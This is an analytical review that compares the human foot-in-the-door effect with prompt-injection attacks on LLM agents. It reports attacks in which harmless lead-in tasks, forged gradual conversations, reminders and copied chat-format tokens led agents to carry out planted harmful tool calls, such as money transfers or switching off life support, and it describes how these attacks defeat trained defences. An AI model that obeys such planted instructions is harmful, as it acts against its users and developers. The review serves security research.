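One reply is that most of these requests were too trivial to affect anyone's self-image. In Guéguen and Fischer-Lokou's street experiment, asking strangers for the time first still raised donations, though telling someone the time is ordinary politeness. If such a small favour can't change people's self-image, something else must have caused the increase.

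A defender of the theory could also say that only similar requests count, so refusing to lend someone money wouldn't undo the effect of answering a survey. Doliński replies that nine of the 12 women in the diary study received at least one request to fill in a questionnaire or survey, and that the first request in the road-sign experiment worked even when it had little in common with the second.

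The diary studies are small and involve only students, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It is a serious problem for the idea that a single favour changes someone's self-image for days. The objection is much weaker when both requests come in one session, where Ferguson and colleagues still found an average effect. Commitment may survive a delay better, because someone who has taken up a cause could refuse many unrelated favours without giving it up.

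### What the theories predict

Theories of the effect in people make predictions about the order and circumstances of the requests, and researchers can test these predictions in any system that seems to show the same effect. The evidence for them varies considerably, even in people.

| Prediction | Reason | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| The first request must come first | People draw conclusions from what they have already done | Standard experiments assume this order and don't test it |
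| The person must carry out the first request | Actions reveal more than promises do, and create more commitment | Odds ratio of 1.47 for carrying it out and 1.16 for only agreeing; a sincere attempt may be enough |
| The person must see the first act as freely chosen | Payment or pressure provides another explanation for it | A $1 payment reduced later help in Burger and Caldwell's study |
| The effect should be larger when the requests are related | A new attitude or commitment matters most for similar requests | Mixed: matching road signs had the largest effect in 1966, but an unrelated petition also worked |
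| Refusing the first request should backfire | People who refuse may see themselves as less helpful | Agreement was 21.9% after a refusal and 33.3% in the control condition, but a smaller request from the same person can reverse this |

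## Does a harmless instruction in a tool output make an agent follow a harmful one?

Research on people doesn't clearly predict whether an agent will follow a harmful request when a web page pairs it with a trivial one. A small first request usually makes people more willing to agree to a larger one, but Chartrand and colleagues found that it made them less willing when the same person made the larger request immediately afterward. Nakash and colleagues tested this pairing on four language models in a study released in 2024 and published at a computational linguistics conference in 2025. Adding a trivial task to the planted text raised the average attack success rate on these models, which were current at the time, from 41.9% to 76.4%.

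### How the experiment worked

The attacks came from InjecAgent, a public benchmark that Qiusi Zhan and colleagues released in 2024. In each case, a user asks an agent for something ordinary, such as a product's details, and the tool output contains a planted instruction. The main results cover 510 cases in which the instruction calls for a single harmful action, such as transferring money. Another 544 cases involve stealing private data, which takes the agent more than one step.

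The tools were simulated. A program searched each of the agent's replies for a tool call, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible result, so the agent could carry on as if the tool had worked. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with the right inputs. The agents' standing instructions were to avoid risky tool calls and to ask the user before making one, so an agent that obeyed the planted text also broke its developer's rules.

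In the control condition, the tool output contained only the harmful instruction. In the comparison condition, the researchers put a harmless request before the same instruction. They tried eight harmless requests, including a sum, a currency conversion, a timer and a weather forecast, and gave the agent a suitable tool for each.

| Model | Harmful instruction alone | With a harmless task (average of eight) | Range across the eight tasks | Difference in points |
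|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 54.1% | 49.7–65.5% | 44.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 66.2% | 57.6–79.5% | 35.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5% | 93.8% | 89.2–96.5% | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 91.6% | 84.2–96.1% | 21.1 |
| Mean | 41.9% | 76.4% | | 34.5 |

Agents followed the harmful instruction more often with the harmless one than in the control, in all 32 combinations of model and task. Using the formula for comparing compliance rates in people, the average increase corresponds to an r of about .35, and the increase for GPT-4o-mini to about .48. The averages from human experiments range from .09 to .17.

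In the data-theft cases, average success rose similarly, from 54.9% to 80.2%, when the harmless task was a sum. The increase varied more between models, though. GPT-4o-mini rose from 25.6% to 80.4%, while Mixtral rose only from 49.0% to 54.8%.

Most of these percentages come from several hundred cases, so chance is very unlikely to explain the main result. It is less clear what the extra task changed, because the small request was not the only difference between the two conditions.

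### The runs that didn't count

Nakash and colleagues left invalid runs, including those with malformed replies, out of their success rates. This matters because the share of valid runs differed greatly between conditions, although they report that it was stable. On average, 71.8% of runs were valid in the control condition and 90.1% with a harmless task. On Llama-3.1 the share rose from 51.2% to 88.8%, so that model's control success rate leaves out nearly half of its runs.

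Multiplying each success rate by the share of valid runs gives an approximate rate over all runs.

| Model | Valid runs, control | Valid runs, harmless task | Success over all runs, control | Success over all runs, harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 95.8% | 8.2% | 51.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.2% | 81.7% | 23.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2% | 94.1% | 39.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.2% | 88.8% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
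| Mean | 71.8% | 90.1% | 27.0% | 68.9% |

When invalid runs are included, the effect grows from about 34 points to about 42, so leaving them out didn't create the result. But some of the larger gain comes from agents producing fewer malformed replies, which helps an attacker without making the agent any more willing to do harm. It is unclear why the extra task reduced malformed replies. Perhaps a simple job with an obvious tool made it easier for the agent to continue in the right format.

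A harsher check counts every invalid control run as a success and every invalid run with a harmless task as a failure. On GPT-4o-mini, the control rate would then be 19.6%, still far below the 51.8% with a harmless task. The control rate would also remain lower on Mixtral (45.5% against 54.1%) and Llama-3 (70.6% against 88.3%). On Llama-3.1, the gain disappears, with a control rate of 84.9% against 81.3% with a harmless task. This assumption is almost certainly too extreme, but it shows that the Llama-3.1 result depends on how the invalid runs would have ended, whereas the GPT-4o-mini result does not.

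### Was it the request or the extra text?

In the published version, Nakash and colleagues describe the attack as a harmless request added before the original planted text. The page with both requests is therefore longer than the control page and contains two instructions instead of one. The researchers report no control with a neutral sentence of the same length, and none with a sentence that mentions a calculation without asking for it.

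Without such a control, a study can't rule out explanations that don't depend on the agent having followed the harmless instruction first. A tool output with two instructions may look more like a list of tasks to carry out. The harmful instruction may stand out less when something else comes before it. Or the longer passage may draw more of the model's attention away from the user's task.

One variant partly fills the gap. The researchers planted the same kinds of harmless request but removed the tools needed to carry them out, so an agent asked for a weather forecast, for example, couldn't get one. If extra text or an extra instruction were enough to produce the effect, this variant should have worked about as well as the main version, but it did worse. Its average success rate was 47.0%, only five points above the control, and on both Llama models it was about three points below the control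 (54.2% against 57.5%, and 67.7% against 70.5%).

GPT-4o-mini is the exception. Without the tool, the attack's success rate on this model rose from 9.3% to 29.0%, an increase 44% as large as the one with the tool. A good part of the effect on this model may therefore not depend on completing the harmless task.

This variant's results are harder to interpret because an agent that tried to carry out the harmless request by calling the missing tool produced an invalid run. The count therefore excludes some of the agents that tried to comply. With invalid runs included, average success was 33.8%, compared with 27.0% in the control condition. Llama-3.1 also moves from slightly below its control to well above it (48.9% against 36.1%), while Llama-3 stays below its control (33.3% against 39.8%).

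The results for individual tasks suggest another reason for caution, which is that the harmless request may have worked best when the agent could carry it out without a tool. Averaged across the four models, success with a missing tool was 56.9% for the sum and 55.8% for counting characters, but 43.8% for the other six tasks together. The two weather tasks were slightly below the control. A language model can add two small numbers or attempt a character count without a tool, but it can't look up the weather. The pattern isn't perfect, because a model can also work out the difference between two times without a tool, and success on that task was only 45.4%.

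When discussing missing tools, the researchers focus on the sum because its results were consistent across models. The sum was also the most successful of the eight requests, so its 15-point gain over the control overstates what a typical impossible request would add.

### Putting the harmless task second

If the foot-in-the-door effect explains why the agent complies, the harmless request should have to come before the harmful one. Nakash and colleagues tested this using a sum as the harmless request. They separately varied whether it appeared before or after the harmful request in the text, and whether the agent was to carry it out before or after the harmful action.

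| Model | Harmful instruction alone | Harmless task first in both respects | Harmless task last in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5% | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 81.8% | 64.2% |

Even when the harmless task came last in both respects, it raised average success by 22 points, more than half of the 40-point gain from putting it first. Having already done a small favour can't explain this part of the effect, because the agent was told to do the harmful task first. Some agents may have done the tasks out of order, but this would have to be very common to explain gains of around 30 points on Mixtral and 27 on Llama-3.

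Order still made some difference. Across all the combinations, placing the harmless request earlier in the text added 13.1 points, whereas having the agent carry it out earlier added only 4.6. The researchers interpret the benefit of putting the harmless request first as a sign that it builds trust. But the two figures fit that interpretation poorly, because trust that came from the agent's own compliance should depend more on when it did the task than on where the request appeared in the text.

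The average of 13.1 also combines very different results across models. An earlier position in the text added 35 points on GPT-4o-mini, but only about six on average on the other three models, including two on Mixtral. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest success rate in the control condition, so perhaps the opening words of the planted text matter most for a model that usually ignores such text, though one model isn't enough to establish that.

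### From thought to action

To explain their result, Nakash and colleagues suggest that a ReAct agent mainly judges whether a request is safe while it is writing its thought. Once an action is in the thought, the agent seldom reconsiders it. The harmless request helps the attacker by getting both requests into the thought together. The researchers suspect that training is why agents seldom reconsider, since developers often train them on transcripts in which a thought leads straight to the matching action.

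To test this, they wrote intentions into the agent's first thought themselves. In the first version, the tool output contained only the harmful instruction, and the thought already included a plan to carry it out. A second version added the harmless task to both the tool output and the thought. A third had both requests in the tool output but only the harmless one in the thought.

| Model | Harmful request; harmful intention in thought | Both requests; both intentions in thought | Both requests; harmless intention only |
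|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98.3% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.7% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Mean | 87.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's results fit the explanation well. The model carried out the harmful instruction in 9.3% of valid runs when it wrote its own thought, and in 95.4% when the researchers wrote the intention for it. If it follows its own intentions as reliably as inserted ones, the harmful action must have entered its thought in only about 10% of control runs (9.3 divided by 0.954) and about 57% of runs with a harmless task. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to do almost all of its resisting before it finishes the thought.

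The results for the two Llama models fit less well with the idea that the harmless task works only by getting the harmful action into the agent's thought. When the researchers inserted the harmful intention without a harmless task, the attack succeeded 79.7% and 77.6% of the time, according to the paper's table (the text gives a figure above 83%). With a harmless task and no inserted thought, it succeeded 93.8% and 91.6% of the time. If the idea were right, the harmless task couldn't push success above the rate at which agents act on such thoughts. Either the harmless task also makes these models more likely to follow through, or an inserted thought is a poor substitute for one that the model writes itself. The comparison is less secure because many replies in the Llama control runs were invalid.

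The version with only the harmless intention comes closest to the human effect, because the agent starts out committed only to the small request. On GPT-4o-mini, inserting this thought between the same two requests raised the success rate from 65.5% to 83.3%. In the data-theft cases, however, it lowered average success from 80.2% to 76.2%, mainly because Llama-3.1 fell from 91.5% to 65.0%. Evidently, starting on the harmless task can help an attack succeed, but it can also distract the agent from a longer one.

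Some agents wrote that the planted request was unusual or unrelated to their task, then carried it out anyway. GPT-4o-mini agents probably seldom expressed such doubt, because stopping the agent whenever a second model detected hesitation in its thought lowered the attack's success rate only from 65.5% to 62.0%. An attacker may not need access to the agent's thoughts to exploit this weakness. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an agent that recognised an action as disallowed but still took it after reading forged reasoning in a web page.

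The claim that agents seldom reconsider may apply only over a few steps. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat and attached a gradual series of persuasive messages to the data they had to read. The agent switched off life-support equipment in 90 episodes. In 45 of these it switched the equipment back on at least once, but in 26 of those 45 it later switched the equipment off again. These agents had many more chances to change course than those in the InjecAgent cases, and they could watch the crew's condition get worse. Their reversals suggest that an agent that follows a harmful thought with a harmful action hasn't necessarily stopped judging what it does.

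### Where the results match the human predictions

The clearest match between people and agents is in the effect of carrying out the first request. In Burger's comparison, people were more likely to comply later if they had completed the first request (odds ratio 1.47) than if they had only agreed to it (1.16). Based on the average rates that Nakash and colleagues report, a harmless task multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 4.5 when the agent had the tool for it, and by about 1.2 when it didn't. The reasons may be quite different, though. An agent that completes a sum has made one successful tool call by following an instruction on a web page. The next call on the list is then a natural continuation, which doesn't require the agent to have drawn any conclusion about itself.

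But both requests arrive from the same source at the same moment, and under those conditions Chartrand and colleagues found that a first request made people less likely to agree to the second. The models showed no such reversal on any of the eight tasks. If people resist because a second request feels like pressure, or because they think they have done their share, the lack of a reversal would make sense in a system that has neither reaction.

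The harmless request doesn't seem to need to resemble the harmful one to work on models. Arithmetic has nothing to do with transferring money, and usually nothing to do with the user's task either. Models don't differ much from people in this respect, because an unrelated petition also worked in the 1966 road-sign experiment.

Theories of the human effect also predict that refusing the first request makes agreement to the second less likely. This could have been tested by comparing runs in which the agent did the sum with runs in which it ignored it, but the published success rates don't separate the two. Such a comparison would need care because agents that ignore the sum are probably better at ignoring planted text in general.

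The order test exposed the largest mismatch with the foot-in-the-door effect. The agent can plan both actions in a single thought, so it may decide to take them before it has done either. "Foot in the door" therefore describes how the attacker arranges the page more accurately than what happens in the model.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the paired comparison, which uses the same harmful instruction alone as the control, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest tests change more than one thing at a time. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a single message with their spread-out attack, the success rate rose from 50.7% to 86.8% on a Llama model and from 81.9% to 93.1% on Qwen-3, both open models. The gain on the Llama model was about as large as the one Nakash and colleagues measured on Llama-3.

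They also varied the number of turns and the amount of rewriting separately, and found that adding turns raised the attack's success rate more than adding rewriting did. On GPT-4o, success rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. But with no turns there is no attack, and each added turn gives the attacker another try as well as making the approach more gradual. The increase therefore can't show that the harmless steps made the agent more willing to comply.

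*ROPE* (2026) tested the same staged attacks on three undefended agents. The attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This confirms that the attacks work outside the original experiment, but how much the staging adds can't be determined from these rates alone.

The best evidence that earlier compliance still matters on 2026 models comes from Xu and colleagues, because their agents had carried out a site's helpful steps before meeting its harmful one. However, those steps gave the agent a good reason to rely on the site by advancing the user's task, whereas a pointless sum gives no such reason. Newer models are also not always more resistant. In the same study, the full attack succeeded 25.0% of the time on GLM-5.1 and 67.9% of the time on the newer GLM-5.3-Flash, which the researchers describe as quicker to act and less inclined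 to check.

Overall success rates are a poor guide to whether the effect has faded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Success ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are hard to compare with the 41.9% in the earlier control condition because most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and the count includes all participants' failed experiments.

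Success rates can differ widely between studies, even on the same model. Rashidi recorded 60% success on GPT-4o-mini with a single harmful instruction in the first tool output, while Nakash and colleagues recorded 9.3%. The wording of the instruction and the choice of tasks can evidently matter more than a harmless lead-in, so measuring what the lead-in adds requires comparing attacks with and without it in the same experiment.

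Attackers in the competition still found harmless openings useful. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and one of the five largest groups began with innocuous content, such as a job application, before turning to the harmful instruction. Its 19 successful attacks worked on nine models and came from nine people, whereas each of the other four groups came from a single person. But the opening was material to read rather than a small request to carry out, and there is no record of how the same instructions would have done without it.

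A direct replication would need fairly few runs. On GPT-4o-mini, the harmless task multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 11.5. If it had the same effect on a model that obeys planted instructions 0.5% of the time, the success rate would rise to about 5.5%, and roughly 180 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. The 510 cases that Nakash and colleagues used would be enough to add a control their study lacked, a neutral sentence as long as the harmless request.

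## Does a smooth change of subject make an injected instruction more likely to be followed?

A harmless lead-in doesn't have to ask the model to do anything. In *TopicAttack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested planted text that imitates a conversation between a user and an assistant, starting on the subject of the page and ending at the attacker's instruction. On GPT-4.1 acting as an agent, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time with this text and 50.8% with the plain instruction. But the text combines several devices, and the researchers didn't compare it with an equally long conversation that changes subject abruptly. The invented conversation clearly helps an attacker in many settings, but nobody seems to have shown that the smooth change of subject is the reason.

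### How the planted conversation works

The attacker in this study can edit a page that the model will read, but can't see the user's request, the developer's instructions or which model is in use. The attacker does know the page's subject, which is usually related to the question that led the model to the page, so the conversation starts with that subject. In one example, the conversation moves from the size of a city to a coffee chain with branches there, and the final instruction asks for an advertisement for the chain.

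Chen and colleagues write the resulting text as

T_inj = T_b ⊕ T_t ⊕ I_inj

where T_b is the page's own text, T_t is the transition, I_inj is the attacker's instruction and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The transition is a series of invented messages:

T_t = (a₀, u₁, a₁, …, u₅, a₅)

The first message, a₀, is a very short assistant reply suggesting that the user's request is already finished. Five exchanges follow, each with a user message (u) and an assistant reply (a), all written by GPT-4o. The assistant replies all show forged agreement, so the model hasn't actually granted any request. A reminder follows the instruction, telling the model to put the instruction ahead of anything later in the text.

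For agents, the researchers instead told GPT-4o to write a conversation in which the assistant is gradually given permission for the harmful action. This version therefore moves towards authorisation as well as towards a new subject, and it produced the headline result on GPT-4.1.

### Results with and without defences

The agent tests used the same 510 InjecAgent cases as Nakash and colleagues' main experiment. The table compares the full attack with the plain instruction and with a forged completion, an older attack that puts only a short false reply before the instruction.

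| Agent's model | Plain instruction | Forged completion | Full conversation and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 71.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 87.3% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.9% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 91.6% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The conversation raised the success rate most on the models that best resisted the plain instruction. On the two Llama-3.1 models, the plain instruction already worked so often that the rate could hardly rise further.

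A plain instruction succeeded 85.9% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Nakash and colleagues reported a rate of only 9.3% on the same cases, but they used stricter scoring. Chen and colleagues counted any call to the attacker's tool as a success, whatever its inputs.

The attack's most striking results came from small chatbots with defences. Each chatbot answered 900 questions from each of two sets, using pages with planted instructions for advertising, phishing or propaganda. One defence, SecAlign, trains a model to follow the user's instruction rather than a planted one. On the first set of questions, five abrupt attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign succeeded between 1.7% and 4.2% of the time, while the full conversation succeeded 90.7% of the time.

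On Llama 3 8B, SecAlign stopped nearly all the attacks, and the conversation succeeded only 0.4% of the time on one set and 0.8% on the other. The model isn't especially resistant on its own, since the attack succeeded 87.9% of the time without a defence and 98.7% with StruQ, another trained defence. Chen and colleagues don't explain why SecAlign worked on this model and failed on its close relative.

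The researchers trained both defences themselves, with the plain instruction as the only example attack. The defences may therefore have failed partly because the models had never seen an instruction at the end of a conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, since SecAlign also blocked several abrupt attacks it hadn't been trained on.

### Was the gradual change tested alone?

Comparing two of the study's checks comes close to isolating the effect of the conversation. In one, the researchers removed the reminder from the conversation. In the other, they gave the forged completion the same invented role labels as the full attack. Both resulting prompts contain a short false reply and the attacker's instruction. The main difference is that the conversation also has five exchanges in the middle.

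| Chatbot and defence | Forged completion, same labels | Conversation, no reminder | Conversation and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 55.4% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 5.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 87.8% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's request repeated after the page | 10.4% | 54.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 3.6% | 59.9% | 90.7% |
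| Qwen2 7B, none | 97.3% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, SecAlign | 0.9% | 73.0% | 92.0% |

On Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign, the five exchanges added about 56 percentage points and the reminder added another 31. Without a defence, the reminder made almost no difference on any of the three models. So the conversation accounts for much of the effect, and the reminder matters mainly when a defence is directing the model back to the user's request.

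However, the five exchanges also make the planted text longer, add five more forged replies and introduce the attacker's subject before the instruction arrives. In the study's phishing example, a forged reply recommends the attacker's web address before the instruction asks the model to output it. The attack counts as successful if the address appears in the answer, so the model has in effect seen an example to copy. A conversation that switched abruptly to the address would supply the same example.

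A direct test could shuffle the first four exchanges and leave the last in place. This would remove the smooth progression but keep the same words, length and forged replies, with the attacker's subject still coming just before the instruction. If the shuffled version worked equally well, gradualness would have added nothing. With the 510 agent cases in each condition, researchers could usually detect a fall of about eight points from the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1.

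The agent version needs such a test even more, because only on chatbots did the researchers remove the reminder and change the labels. On agents, the 28-point gain over the plain instruction could come from the change of subject, the forged replies, the growing permission, the reminder or a mixture of these.

Another check moved the planted text from the end of the page to a random place inside it. For GPT-4.1 as a chatbot, this cut the plain instruction's success rate from 28.6% to 5.9%, but the full attack's rate barely changed (100% to 99.4%). After the move, the page usually returns to its own subject straight after the attacker's text. An abrupt change after the instruction therefore barely weakens the full attack, although the reminder may protect it.

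*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) ran a similar control on attacks typed by users in chat. It presented the same content either as a conversation or as one continuous text, and the conversation succeeded more often. The conversational form therefore plausibly contributes something beyond the extra words, but the comparison doesn't separate a gradual approach from an abrupt one, because both versions had the same content.

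### Perplexity and attention

Chen and colleagues offer two measurements to explain why the attack works. The first is perplexity, which measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an instruction of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier text)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the instruction. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If the text before the instruction raises those probabilities to 1 in 5, it falls to 5. The planted instruction had a lower perplexity after the invented conversation than in the abrupt attacks.

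The researchers also measured attention scores, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when a model works out the next one. They divided the average score on the planted instruction by the average score on the user's instruction, so a ratio of 2 would mean that the planted instruction received twice as much weight. Their attack had the highest ratio of those they compared, whether the model was undefended or protected by StruQ or SecAlign. Attacks with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

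The researchers describe low perplexity as a possible contributing factor but present the shift in attention as the underlying reason the attack succeeds. Neither measurement can establish a cause, because the attacks also differ in length, wording and forged replies, any of which could change both the measurement and the success rate.

Lower perplexity also doesn't show that the subject changed gradually, because an instruction about a coffee chain becomes less surprising once the text has mentioned that chain, however abruptly. Perplexity also can't explain the reminder's effect. A language model calculates each token's probability from the text before it, so a reminder placed after the instruction doesn't change the instruction's perplexity. Yet the reminder raised the success rate by 31 points on Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign.

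It is unclear whether high attention to the planted instruction causes the model to follow it. A model that is about to write an advertisement has to draw on the words that say what to advertise, so the high attention could instead be part of carrying out the instruction.

To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the internal signal while leaving the text alone. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) did this with patterns in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, that were linked to following planted instructions. To pass the full test, a pattern had to make the model follow such instructions less often when it was subtracted and more often when it was added. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding one pattern raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Two other patterns distinguished attacks cleanly but did not steer the model's behaviour. The attention ratio could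 be either kind of signal, and Chen and colleagues report no experiment that would show which.

### Imitating the chat format

Chen and colleagues made up the labels in their conversation from ordinary text. An attacker can also copy the special tokens that mark each message's role. This is a direct attempt to cause source confusion and needs no gradual approach.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested the effects of format and conversation separately. They planted either a single instruction or a seven-turn conversation, each in plain text or in the target model's own chat format. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, which break the harmful instruction into harmless-looking steps and end with the assistant agreeing to it. The table gives averages for six open models on InjecAgent and on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel booking.

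| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Conversation, plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Instruction, model's chat format | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Conversation, model's chat format | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The chat format alone added about 31 points on InjecAgent and 27 on AgentDojo. The lead-up conversation added only six or seven more.

In plain text, the conversation's effect depended on the benchmark. It cut average success by about half on InjecAgent, where Llama-4's rate fell from 50.1% to 16.6%, and almost quadrupled it on AgentDojo, where Qwen-3's rose from 17.5% to 60.9%. The conversation differed from the single instruction in more than the number of turns, because it replaced the instruction's attention-grabbing opening line with a claim that the user had made an additional request.

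The poor result on InjecAgent doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' gains on the same benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote one conversation for each harmful instruction without fitting it to the page, so these conversations don't begin on the page's subject. Perhaps that is why they did worse in plain text, which would suggest that a smooth start helps. But the studies also used different models, labels and reminders, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

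Chang and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation, up to about 14 turns. The attack success rate stayed roughly level, while the agents completed fewer of their users' own tasks. If small steps persuaded the model, dividing the approach into more steps should have raised the success rate. This counts somewhat against gradualness, though a short conversation may already be gradual enough. Extra turns did raise success in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but each extra turn was also another attempt, whereas Chang and colleagues' whole conversation arrives in a single tool output.

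The researchers also tested whether the format works merely by adding text. They replaced characters in the copied labels with lookalikes from other alphabets, so the labels looked almost the same to a person but gave the model different tokens. On AgentDojo, the success rate for a single instruction fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on GPT-oss. These rates match those for a plain-text instruction, so the labels helped only when the model could recognise them.

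Copying the format also raised the attacker's share of attention across the two instructions, from 47.4% to 54.5% on Qwen-3 and from 48.6% to 67.9% on GPT-oss. An attack can therefore draw attention to its instruction without changing the subject. On InjecAgent, the benchmark that supplied the text for this analysis, GPT-oss had the larger shift in attention but the smaller gain in attack success (14 points, compared with 31 on Qwen-3). GPT-oss had the larger gain on AgentDojo, however, and two models are too few to show how attention and success are related.

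### Later tests

Two studies tested Chen and colleagues' attack alongside a short forged completion on other models. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged results over four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested three open models of different sizes on 694 questions from one of the sets in the original study.

| Study | Models and defence | Forged completion | Full conversation and reminder |
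|---|---|---|---|
| *Know Thy Enemy* | Four small models, none | 93.6% | 88.4% |
| *Know Thy Enemy* | Four small models, ISE | 30.3% | 78.6% |
| *Know Thy Enemy* | Four small models, Meta SecAlign | 7.7% | 29.0% |
| *Know Thy Enemy* | Four small models, InstruCoT | 4.1% | 12.3% |
| *MINE* | Llama-3.1-70B, none | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| *MINE* | Llama-3.1-70B, user's request repeated | 16.0% | 79.7% |
| *MINE* | Qwen3-30B, none | 91.5% | 98.6% |
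| *MINE* | Qwen3-30B, user's request repeated | 29.4% | 53.0% |
| *MINE* | Llama-3.2-3B, none | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| *MINE* | Llama-3.2-3B, user's request repeated | 73.9% | 40.5% |

Against undefended models, the long conversation was about as effective as a short false reply, and sometimes less so. It was more effective than the false reply when a model had a defence, as in the original study. The trained defences ISE, Meta SecAlign and InstruCoT each did worse against the conversation than against the false reply. *Know Thy Enemy* attributes ISE's weakness to the way the attack blurs the boundary between the planted instruction and the text around it.

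That explanation fits a long imitation of a chat as well as it fits a smooth change of subject. Both studies used the whole attack, including the reminder, so they don't show what role gradualness plays. The smallest model is an exception to the general pattern, because the conversation did worse on it with and without a defence. Perhaps a model with three billion parameters loses track of the attacker's instruction in a longer text, but Phan and colleagues don't test this.

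Stock attacks rarely work on some newer commercial models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that a forged completion succeeded 0.4% of the time on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.7% of the time on GPT-5.1. Attacks written by hand for each scenario did only slightly better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. The earlier experiments make it hard to predict from these low rates whether a longer conversation would fail too. On Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign, a forged completion succeeded only 3.6% of the time, but the full attack succeeded 90.7% of the time. On Llama 3 8B with the same defence, both stayed below 1%.

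## Does earlier harmless material make a model more compliant or more cautious?

Attack researchers look for lead-ins that help an attacker, so they can easily miss harmless material that makes a model less compliant. For example, in August 2026 Til Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in ordinary chat for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. After answering one harmless question, every model became less likely to grant the user's next request on the same topic. Average compliance fell by 17.8 percentage points, from about 26% to 8%.

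Each of the 60 target requests was for a negative opinion about one kind of real institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. In the control condition, the user made the target request straight away. In the other condition, the user first asked a neutral question, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and made the target request after the model answered. Jordan ran each version ten times per model and counted a reply as compliance only when two judge models from other companies agreed that it gave the opinion.

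The fall in compliance ranged from 3.7 points on Opus 4.8 to 34.5 on GPT-5 mini. It was smallest on Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 because they rarely complied even when asked directly, so their compliance could not fall much further.

In this arrangement, as in the one where Chartrand and colleagues found a reverse effect in people, the same person follows a small request immediately with a more demanding one. But the models may have refused for a different reason. Two AI coders examined one refusal of each of the 60 direct requests and agreed in 53 cases that the model had declined because it lacked the information to answer. They never agreed that it had declined because the request was wrong. The neutral question therefore seems to have made the models less likely to guess, which isn't the same as being more careful about harm.

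The drop also disappeared with other requests. Jordan repeated the comparison on 399 model-request pairs, using requests from public refusal tests that the model sometimes refused. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Going by the published differences, a harmless opening question made no difference on Opus 5 or Haiku 4.5, and changed compliance by between −3 and +5 points on three other models. Each request ran only once per condition, so changes that small are weak evidence of an effect.

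All these requests came from the user, and the models had no tools. A planted instruction usually calls for an action, so it is more like the requests for usable content than the requests for opinions. Jordan's result is therefore weak evidence that an innocent exchange would protect an agent, but better evidence that an earlier exchange can greatly change compliance even if it contains no persuasion.

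### After the model has refused something

Jordan's main subject was the door-in-the-face technique, in which a smaller request follows a refused larger one. In the original 1975 field experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. A preregistered replication in 2021 found the effect again, although its average size in meta-analyses is only about r = .07 to .15.

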